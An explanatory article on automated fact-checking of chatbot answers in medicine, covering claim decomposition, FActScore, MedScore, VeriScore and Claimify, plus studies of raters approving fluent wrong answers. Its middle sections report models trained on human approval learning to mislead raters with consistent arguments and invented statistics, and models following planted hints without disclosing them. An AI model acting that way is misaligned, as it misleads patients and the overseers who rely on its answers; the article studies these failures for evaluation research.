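# Automated fact-checking of AI answers in medicine and other expert fields

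## What does an automated fact-checker do with an AI answer?

An automated fact-checker is a program that picks out the factual claims in a text, looks for evidence on each one and gives a verdict. Researchers first built these programs to check news stories and other human writing. Since 2023 they have increasingly used them to check answers from large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A language model writes by predicting likely words, and its sentences can be just as fluent when they are wrong. A wrong medical answer can injure someone, but medicine has a large published literature to check answers against. Fluent wrong answers are also a problem in law and scientific research.

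The *checker* is the whole system that takes in an answer and returns verdicts. A *claim* is a statement in the answer that can be judged true or false, and the *verifier* is the part of the checker, usually another language model, that judges one claim at a time. Checkers judge claims separately because answers are rarely all good or all bad, and a single verdict would hide the mixture. The University of Oxford (2026) described a study in which members of the public used chatbots to work through medical scenarios written by doctors. The replies often mixed good and poor recommendations, and participants had trouble working out what to do.

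### One answer, step by step

Suppose a woman of 68 tells a chatbot that she takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and that she has sprained her knee. She asks whether ibuprofen would help. The chatbot replies:

> Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug that relieves pain and lowers fever. It can irritate the stomach, so many people take it with food. Adults who buy it without a prescription can take up to 2,400 mg a day. Most people with a sprained knee walk normally within three days of starting it.

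In the first step, *decomposition*, the checker splits the answer into claims. Many checkers keep splitting until each is an *atomic claim*, which states a single fact. Each claim has to make sense alone, so the checker replaces "it" with, for example, "ibuprofen". In the second step, the checker searches for evidence, here in drug leaflets and medical textbooks. In the third step, the verifier compares each claim with what the search found.

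| Atomic claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen is an anti-inflammatory drug. | Textbook agrees | Supported |
| Ibuprofen relieves pain. | Textbook agrees | Supported |
| Ibuprofen lowers fever. | Textbook agrees | Supported |
| Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach. | Leaflet agrees | Supported |
| Many people take ibuprofen with food. | Leaflet agrees | Supported |
| Adults who buy ibuprofen without a prescription can take up to 2,400 mg a day. | Leaflet gives a limit of 1,200 mg | Not supported |
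| Most people with a sprained knee walk normally within three days of starting ibuprofen. | Nothing on this point | Not supported |

The *factuality score* is the share of claims that the checker accepts: five out of seven, or 71%.

Working systems follow the same plan. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) built and tested a medical checker, described in *MedScore*. In one version, a language model splits each sentence into claims, and a search program fetches the ten most relevant passages for each claim from a medical collection. A second language model then reads the claim with the passages and answers "true" or "false". The score is the share of claims marked true.

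### What a verdict means

*Supported* means that the evidence consulted backs the claim, but a supported claim can still be false. Some prescribing guides allow 2,400 mg of ibuprofen a day under a doctor's supervision. If the search had found one of those guides instead of the leaflet, a careless verifier might have accepted the dose, and the claim would have been supported but false for people buying the drug off the shelf. A true claim can also be unsupported if it is too new or too obscure for the collection to cover. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which made this kind of scoring popular, openly accepts the limitation. It judges claims against a named source that users would consider reliable and does not try to settle what is true everywhere.

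The two rejected claims in the table failed for different reasons. The leaflet contradicts the claim about the dose, but the evidence doesn't address the claim about a three-day recovery. Many checkers give both kinds of claim the same label. Huang and colleagues give an example in which an answer tells a massage therapist that most surgeons recommend four to eight weeks off demanding physical work after the removal of a wrist cyst. The verifier marked this "false" because a retrieved passage did not specify such a recommendation, which doesn't show that the advice was wrong. The answer was a doctor's reply that a language model had expanded under instructions to leave the doctor's recommendations unchanged.

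Human annotators also use one label both for claims that a source contradicts and for claims that it doesn't mention. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 claims that their annotators had marked as not supported. For 13 of them, they found a Wikipedia sentence that directly contradicted the claim. For 7 others, the relevant page didn't mention something that it should have mentioned if the claim were true. Three of the 30 labels were annotators' mistakes.

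A checker can also decline to give a verdict when the evidence is too weak, which is called *abstention*. Its *coverage* is the share of claims that do get a verdict. If the checker abstains on the three-day recovery, its coverage is six out of seven (86%) and the score on the remaining claims rises to five out of six (83%). The score rises even though the answer is the same, so a factuality score means little without knowing how the checker handles abstentions.

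A program that checks only the sentences in an answer also can't detect what the answer leaves out. Without its last two sentences, the ibuprofen answer would score 100% but give no dose. Min and colleagues state explicitly that a model may score higher on their measure if it writes fewer facts or often refuses to answer. *12 most accurate AI models for medical questions*, an article in the trade publication ICT&health, covers a comparison of AI models in which patients could have come to serious harm in 22% of cases. In 77% of those cases, the fault was a failure to recommend a necessary action, not incorrect advice.

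Ibuprofen does relieve pain, but taking it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, and a pharmacist would probably suggest something else to this woman. None of the seven claims mentions warfarin. If the dose were corrected to 1,200 mg, the checker would accept that claim too, because it is true of adults in general, but the answer would still be a bad one for her. To catch this, a checker would need her question as well as the answer, and would have to treat "ibuprofen is suitable for this person" as a claim that the answer implies.

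### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker can go wrong in two ways. It makes a *missed error* when it accepts a false claim, and raises a *false alarm* when it rejects a true one. To count them, researchers compare its verdicts with *reference labels*, the verdicts that they take as correct for the purpose of the test, usually an expert's. Take an invented test on 100 claims, of which an expert judged 20 false:

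| | Checker rejects | Checker accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 12 (caught) | 8 (missed errors) | 20 |
| True claims | 6 (false alarms) | 74 (correctly accepted) | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

*Precision* is the share of rejected claims that really are false: 12 of 18, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of false claims that the checker rejects: 12 of 20, or 60%. A checker can buy recall by rejecting almost everything, or precision by rejecting only the most blatant errors, so researchers often report a single figure that suffers when either is low. The *false-class F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

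F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.60 ÷ (0.67 + 0.60) ≈ 0.63

Accuracy alone makes this checker look better than it is. It gave 86 correct verdicts out of 100, but a program that accepted every claim would have got 80 right while catching none of the false ones, a recall of zero.

The factuality score can make the checker look even more accurate. The checker accepted 82 claims and the expert accepted 80, so its score is only two points off despite 14 wrong verdicts. The errors largely cancel because missed errors raise the score and false alarms lower it. A checker may therefore be good enough for ranking chatbots but still be a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is safe to act on.

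### From news claims to medical answers

Journalists have long checked politicians' statements by hand, and computer scientists began by automating that work one sentence at a time. In the research that Min and colleagues built on, a program typically compared a single claim with a large source such as Wikipedia or the scientific literature. Language models changed the task because their answers run to many sentences, and a single sentence may be only partly right. In the ChatGPT text that Min and colleagues examined, sentences contained an average of 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

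Their response was FActScore. For an answer *y* and a knowledge source *C*, the rule is:

f(y) = (number of atomic claims in y that C supports) ÷ (number of atomic claims in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it does not refuse to answer. The formula rests on three assumptions: nobody could reasonably dispute whether *C* supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and *C* does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the formula and all three assumptions.

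Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly suit this kind of checking. They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia pages, asked three systems for a biography of each, and paid freelancers to split the text into atomic claims and check them against Wikipedia. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from about 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. A lost point did not always mean a false claim. PerplexityAI lost more points to irrelevant material, much of it copied from search results, than to unsupported statements.

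Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version and ran it on 6,500 biographies from 13 more models. It estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2%. That error figure doesn't apply to single claims, because opposite mistakes can cancel out in the overall score.

All three assumptions fit medical answers poorly. Guidelines conflict, and a wrong dose matters more than a wrong remark about fever. Biographies are mostly plain statements about one person, but Huang and colleagues found medical answers full of suggestions ("I recommend you take ibuprofen"), instructions and conditions ("If the pain gets worse, you should call a doctor"). The older methods split such sentences badly.

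### How often health chatbots go wrong

Houston reported in the Irish Times in June 2026 that a fifth of the answers in a test of five chatbots were "highly problematic" (*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*). The press release behind the story, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, led with the combined figure. Both figures come from Tiller and colleagues' 2026 paper in BMJ Open, *Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation*.

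In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked each of five chatbots 50 questions, ten each on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each field rated the answers. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, about half in total. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The chatbots consistently sounded confident and refused only two questions, so an answer's tone gave readers little warning that it might be problematic. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list of references.

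BMJ Group explained that "problematic" covered any answer that could plausibly lead a lay person to ineffective treatment or to harm if followed without professional guidance. The experts also looked at completeness and at false balance between scientific and unscientific views, so an answer could be problematic even if every sentence in it was supported. Tiller and colleagues wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the rate of problematic answers may well be lower for ordinary questions. A study led by Penn State researchers, also from 2026, used everyday health questions and found answers nearly 76% accurate.

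The audit tested chatbots that are now old, including ChatGPT 3.5, released in 2022, and Grok 2, according to PsyPost. A paper on a wrist injury, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, tested newer ones. Eight of 44 answers contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none, and no answer met the criterion for potentially harmful advice. With only one injury and eleven answers per chatbot, the sample is too small to estimate the rate of serious mistakes. But the results do suggest that errors are getting rarer in the better systems, which makes readers less likely to expect the errors that remain.

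### How approval becomes a training signal

Some of these errors may survive because people liked the answers that contained them. Developers commonly tune chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides into three steps. First, developers train a language model to respond to users' questions. Next, they show *raters* pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask them to pick the better one, and use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the reward model's predicted probability that a rater prefers the first is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Finally, the language model writes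 new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly. Unless the raters looked things up, nothing in this process checks the answers against evidence. If a rater prefers the confident ibuprofen answer to a hesitant one with the correct dose, the comparison records only that preference, so the 2,400 mg enters the training data as part of the better answer.

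## Why do people approve fluent answers that are wrong?

To check an ibuprofen dose, a rater has to find the right leaflet and read it, but seeing that the answer reads well takes only a few seconds. A rater in a hurry will rely on signs that are quick to judge, such as how confident, detailed and coherent the answer sounds. These signs are some evidence of accuracy, because people who know a subject often write about it with confidence and detail. But a language model can produce them whether or not it has the facts right.

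### Confidence hides mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined what influences raters' overall scores. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts, including news summaries and how-to guides, from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. The crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), presumably because anyone can spot a refusal without looking anything up.

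In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. They then carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in the assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' check found fewer. Training a model on such judgments would penalize hedging even where the hedged answers were more accurate. Complicated language had no such effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

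Across all the texts, assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may sound more confident, so this correlation doesn't establish that assertiveness raises quality scores. But there are signs that people form a general impression first, and that it influences their other judgements. Crowdworkers found more factual errors in a text when it appeared under the wrong question, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the question. Hosking and colleagues also cite a study of programming questions by Kabir and colleagues (2023), in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors but people still preferred them to human answers 39% of the time. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to the answers' wordy, chatty style.

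### What training on approval leaves behind

Training on raters' choices discourages only the mistakes that raters notice. It can even make unnoticed mistakes more common if they are worded confidently.

Training can make a chatbot wrong less often and still raise the share of its mistakes that people believe, even if the chatbot becomes no more persuasive. Suppose a chatbot gets 40 of 100 answers wrong. Twenty of the mistakes are clumsy, and raters accept 2 of them. The other 20 are smooth, and raters accept 16. Raters therefore accept 18 of the 40 wrong answers, or 45%. If training then fixes every clumsy mistake and none of the smooth ones, raters accept 16 of the remaining 20, or 80%.

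In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. They distinguished three kinds of reward: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and the automatic score that stands in for that approval during training.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters could read the passage and had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a given problem, and raters had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own test cases. The raters were 35 experienced readers hired through the freelance site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors,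 and 10 students who knew Python well. They judged the model's answers to 250 questions per task, some written before training and some after, without knowing which were which.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways. One used a task-specific reward model, built from people's judgments of similar arguments. The other used a general reward model, built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers. For the programming task, the researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model. They instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because their raters typically wrote two or three simple tests per program.

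| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that raters got wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Under the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and raters accepted many more of the wrong answers to these questions after training. This rules out the sorting effect in the invented example, where the 20 surviving mistakes were just as believable before training.

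The raters worked at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people.

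Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, so raters could easily see that something was wrong. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more plausible. One rater agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. The trained programming model wrote tangled code, so raters relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the approval-based rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

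The models were small, with about seven billion parameters each, and were built on systems released in 2023. The raters were competent, but they had limited time and gave a single verdict on each answer. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time or expertise would have kept them from approving wrong answers.

### A disputed experiment

Wen and colleagues presented their paper in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2026 ICLR listed a critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had meant to build on the work, but when they re-ran the reading task, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. They then checked the code and found two problems. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the story. The language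 model was given the story, but cut so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of questions had become unanswerable. On those questions, the language model could only guess and argue persuasively for its guess, and the reward model had no way to check whether the argument was true.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward. They used a newer model, gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model, and had the language model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the story again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen when they re-ran the original set-up. So the missing text explains much of the difference, and the choice of model explains some of it.

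Wen and colleagues defended both choices in a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique. They wrote that common training software cuts long texts short and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones. They also said they had deliberately kept the story from the reward model, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues answer that Wen's paper mentions neither choice and presents its set-up as standard practice.

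The critique does not overturn the human results. Raters could read the whole passage and still accepted around two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, and they re-ran only one of the three set-ups. They also found some cut text in the programming task, but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there. They do not doubt that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But the critique weakens the claim that ordinary training produces misleading answers by default. The model had little to learn except persuasion when neither it nor its judge could see enough of the story, whereas getting the answer right was a good way to earn reward when both could read it.

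Rating medical answers probably falls in between. A rater has some medical knowledge, or at least common sense, and can reject plainly absurd advice. But a rater who doesn't open the leaflet can't judge a detail like the 2,400 mg dose any better than a reward model that wasn't given the story.

### Answers that agree with the user

An answer can also win approval by telling people what they already think, which researchers call *sycophancy*. Sharma and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Hosking and colleagues, found that training on people's preferences can make models' answers more sycophantic and less truthful.

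Recent models still follow wrong suggestions on medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without a hint, the three models got between 86% and 92% right. When the prompt ended with a hint that a wrong option was correct, ChatGPT chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases.

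The hint stated the answer as a fact, so the models may have relied on it as information rather than agreed with it to please the user. The experiment also doesn't show that preference training caused the behaviour. It does show that readers may have little evidence of what shaped an answer. Someone who asks "ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, isn't it?" could get an explanation that looks like independent medical reasoning, with no sign that the wording of the question decided the answer.

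### Lay readers and medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether ordinary readers can tell good medical answers from bad ones. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public's questions, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as highly accurate if nobody said "no" and at most two said "maybe". By this rule, 56% of the AI answers were highly accurate and 44% were of low accuracy. The researchers then drew 30 AI answers of each kind and 30 doctors' answers, and showed each participant ten of these answers at random.

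In the first experiment, 98 people judged whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for accurate AI answers and 50% for inaccurate ones, about the same as chance. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

A further 96 people rated the answers without being told the source:

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
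|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy AI answers did at least as well as the doctors' on every measure, though the differences were not statistically significant. All three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words, so length doesn't explain the result. Participants found the AI answers easier to understand, and some of the doctors' replies in the paper have typing errors and clipped phrases that make them hard to read. As PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* points out, doctors tend to contribute to such forums voluntarily and may not be giving their best answers. The comparison therefore makes the AI look somewhat better than it should. The small gap between the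 two kinds of AI answer is harder to explain away. Readers called 87% of the less accurate ones valid, only eight percentage points fewer than the accurate ones.

Some of the answers that lay readers "wrongly" trusted may have been better than their "low accuracy" label. Three "maybes" and a "yes" were enough for that label, so some of these answers may have contained no definite mistake. The physicians who set the labels also appear to have known that they were judging an AI. In an additional test, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers as significantly less accurate than doctors' answers, but there was no significant difference when physicians didn't know the source. The study is also limited by its participants, who were mostly between 18 and 49 and were only imagining themselves as patients.

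A journal version, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, followed in NEJM AI in 2025. It still uses answers from GPT-3. Newer chatbots make fewer mistakes, so readers see bad answers less often, but that is no reason to think they have become better at recognising them.

### Doctors' preferences

Doctors should recognise more errors than lay readers do, but they too miss some of the mistakes that researchers plant to test them. Their preferences also reflect much besides accuracy. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) let clinicians put their own questions to two randomly chosen models and pick the better answer. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had recorded 1,571 preferences and given reasons for 153 of them. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Some clinicians who praised the detail may have taken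 the accuracy for granted.

The preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. After adjusting for differences between the models and for other features of style, Wu, Wu and colleagues found that length no longer predicted which answer was preferred, but bold text and lists still did. The adjustment hardly changed the ranking of the models, which is good news for anyone using the ranking to choose a chatbot. It is less reassuring for training, because a reward model learns from the individual choices, including those decided by formatting.

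Seniority also seems to affect which answers doctors prefer. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) describes a masked comparison between answers from AMIE, Google's experimental medical AI, and answers by the doctors who had written up the cases. Consultants, the most senior group, preferred AMIE's answer 36% of the time, fellows 55% and residents, who are still in training, 67%. Fluent writing may not explain the junior doctors' preference, because the raters also scored AMIE higher on all five of the specific points they assessed. For instance, they judged that AMIE had included the probable diagnosis in 90.7% of cases, against 80.3% for the doctors who wrote up the cases. The consultants may have seen faults that the residents missed, or they may have preferred the way a colleague writes.

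Doctors also disagree with one another about current systems. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, on five qualities, including accuracy. Two physicians who judged the same pair agreed between 74% and 77% of the time, depending on the quality. OpenEvidence sent out the surveys under a plan agreed with the researchers.

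Rating each quality of an answer separately can reveal weaknesses that a single score would hide. In *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), seven physicians scored four chatbots' answers about type 2 diabetes on five qualities. ERNIE Bot, from the Chinese company Baidu, gave direct, step-by-step instructions and earned high marks for procedure, but the physicians found its factual accuracy poor where safety was at stake.

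### Asking raters to mark the errors

If a single preference hides factual errors, developers can ask raters to mark the errors instead. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tried this on short answers to factual questions. Workers received passages containing the evidence and marked three kinds of error in each answer: irrelevant or repetitive parts, incorrect or unverifiable parts, and missing information. The researchers then trained a separate reward model to predict each kind.

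Ordinary preference training gives an answer one score at the end. Here, the factuality model scores every sentence, +1 if it predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one, and training multiplies each score by 0.5. If its predictions were correct for the four sentences of the ibuprofen answer, their rewards would be +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Training would penalize the claims about the dose and the three-day recovery but still reward the sound advice about the stomach.

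The marking took about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers. In a human evaluation of 200 test questions, the model trained this way made fewer factual errors than one trained on preferences. Workers also found its answer more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. Yet their overall preferences were fairly close, with 30.5% for the new method, 24.5% for the old and 45% ties. Overall preferences only weakly reflected the improvement in accuracy.

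Preference training also greatly reduced factual errors in this study compared with the starting model, a better result than the findings of Wen and colleagues might suggest. The workers had the evidence beside them and were told to base their preferences on all the errors they could find. This fits what Chandna and colleagues saw when they gave the reward model the full story. Approval is a better guide to truth when the person or program giving it can check the answer against a source.

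The method's three rewards conflict with one another. When Wu, Hu and colleagues put more weight on relevance, the answers got shorter and the share of sentences that passed the factuality model fell from 82% to 76%. That model's labels matched the workers' on only 77.8% of sentences, and it was often wrong when a sentence heavily rephrased the evidence instead of copying it. A more accurate reward model might not have solved the problem. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports experiments on the same data in which moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than highly accurate ones did.

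Raters who mark errors still have to look things up. Wu, Hu and colleagues gave their workers the relevant passages, but a rater marking the ibuprofen answer would have to suspect the dose enough to look for the leaflet, and then find it.

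## How should an answer be split into checkable claims?

A checker looks up every claim it extracts, whether or not the claim looks suspicious, but it looks up only those claims. If decomposition drops the sentence about the ibuprofen dose, the error in the dose goes unchecked. If it garbles the sentence, the verifier judges a claim that isn't in the answer.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, illustrate the problem with an invented sentence: "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician who also wrote on philosophy, so the sentence is half right. Its score depends on how a program splits it:

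| Claims extracted | True | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Babbage was a mathematician. | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Babbage was a mathematician. Babbage was a philosopher. Babbage was a food critic. Babbage was French. | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Babbage was a French mathematician. Babbage was a philosopher and food critic. | 0 of 2 | 0% |

Wanner and colleagues also ran several splitting methods on the same set of machine-written biographies, and the FActScores changed with the method. On average, the original sentences supported 42.3 claims per biography from the most thorough method and 20.0 from the least thorough. A FActScore therefore partly reflects the splitting method, although people usually read it as a measure of the model that wrote the text.

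### Three ways to extract claims

FActScore prompts a language model to break each sentence into "independent facts" and keeps all the output. The splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". A program could split this into one claim per state, but it could also go further and extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". Trivial claims like the last one are nearly always true, so they raise the score. FActScore also leaves pronouns in place. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, quote one of its claims, "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing who "his" refers to.

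Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only verifiable claims. They define these as claims that describe a single event or state, with any details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. The program reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace "he" with a name. It skips opinions, fiction and advice. Human judges preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to those from SAFE, another successor to FActScore, in 334 of 360 comparisons.

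VeriScore also changes the scoring, so that a model can't do well just by writing very little. If an answer has S supported claims out of N, and a typical answer in that field contains K claims, then:

precision = S ÷ N, recall = S ÷ K (at most 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as in the false-class F1. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 0.8. If K is 16, its recall is 8/16, or 0.5, and its score is 0.62. Researchers still use this measure. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) has it as its main metric and computes it with GPT-5. But recall here counts supported claims without weighing their importance, so an answer that omits a vital warning can make up for it with any other supported fact.

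Metropolitansky and Larson at Microsoft Research built Claimify, which splits answers into claims in three stages. A language model first selects the sentences that contain something verifiable and cuts out the rest. It then looks for ambiguity, such as an unclear "they" or a phrase that could attach to two different nouns, and discards any sentence whose meaning the context doesn't settle. Finally, it splits each remaining sentence into claims, with square brackets around any words it inferred from the context to show that they are less certain than the rest.

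On 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, at least 99% of the claims from both Claimify and VeriScore followed from the source text, but Claimify's claims covered 88% of the verifiable pieces of information, compared with 56% for VeriScore.

Neither program fully solved the problem of missing context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric cars in which a guest supports government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" is clear on its own, but a search might find that Smith opposes regulating something else. To measure this problem, they compared each claim with a version that included as much context as possible. For about a fifth of the claims from every method they tried, the extra context changed the verdict or meant that the original evidence was no longer enough. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language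 Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors read 410 non-medical claims and found that only 3.2% needed surrounding text to be understood. The two results are compatible, since a claim can be easy to understand and still lack a detail that matters.

Claimify and VeriScore both discard advice. That makes sense for a travel tip, which is neither true nor false, but in a medical answer the advice is often the part that can hurt someone.

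### Seven faults in one medical sentence

Huang and colleagues drew up a list of the ways in which splitting goes wrong in medical answers, and designed MedScore to avoid them. All seven can occur with one invented sentence:

> I spoke to your doctor, and because you take warfarin, you should use paracetamol rather than ibuprofen for your knee.

A good claim would be: "For people who take warfarin, paracetamol is a better choice than ibuprofen for knee pain." The faulty versions look like this:

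| Fault | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | The speaker spoke to the patient's doctor. | No medical source could confirm it. |
| Invented | Paracetamol works faster than ibuprofen. | The sentence doesn't contain this. |
| Incomplete | Paracetamol is a better choice than ibuprofen for knee pain. | The condition about warfarin is missing. |
| Badly structured | Use paracetamol rather than ibuprofen if you take warfarin. | An instruction is hard to match with a textbook statement. |
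| Context-dependent | It is a better choice than ibuprofen for people who take warfarin. | "It" could be any drug. |
| Redundant | The good claim, plus "Paracetamol is a better choice for people who take warfarin." | One fact counts twice. |
| Omitted | No claim | The advice goes unchecked. |

Incomplete claims are especially dangerous because a false statement can become true when part of it is left out. Suppose the answer had instead told the woman that ibuprofen is fine for her knee even though she takes warfarin. Without the condition, the claim becomes "ibuprofen is fine for knee pain", and a leaflet would support it. Huang and colleagues saw this in their tests, where overly general claims matched many passages and the verifier accepted them even though they were false in the specific case.

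MedScore gives a language model each sentence with its context, detailed instructions about the faults and ten worked examples. The model drops small talk and turns advice into statements. For example, "Take ibuprofen for your pain" becomes a claim that ibuprofen is helpful for pain. This makes the advice checkable, but a treatment can be helpful in general and still be the wrong one to recommend. The instructions also replace phrases such as "your partner" with general ones such as "people with this condition", so details about the patient are lost unless the model writes them into the claim.

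Two of the researchers then checked by hand every claim the programs had extracted from ten chatbot answers. A claim is "valid" if it has none of the faults above, whether or not it is true.

| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 212 | 86 | 24 |
| Valid claims | 36 (17%) | 64 (74%) | 22 (92%) |
| Unverifiable | 37% | 9% | 4% |
| Context-dependent | 24% | 3.5% | 0% |
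| Incomplete | 14% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Redundant | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| Badly structured | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| Invented | 7% | 1% | 4% |

(FActScore's faults add up to more than its invalid claims because one claim can have several.)

VeriScore had the highest share of valid claims, but MedScore found almost three times as many valid ones. The comparison favours MedScore somewhat, because its designers judged the claims, using the list of faults they had written into its instructions. The sample was also small, at ten answers. But the difference in quantity also appears in the full set of 300 answers, where FActScore extracted an average of 28.6 claims per answer, MedScore 11.9 and VeriScore 3.9.

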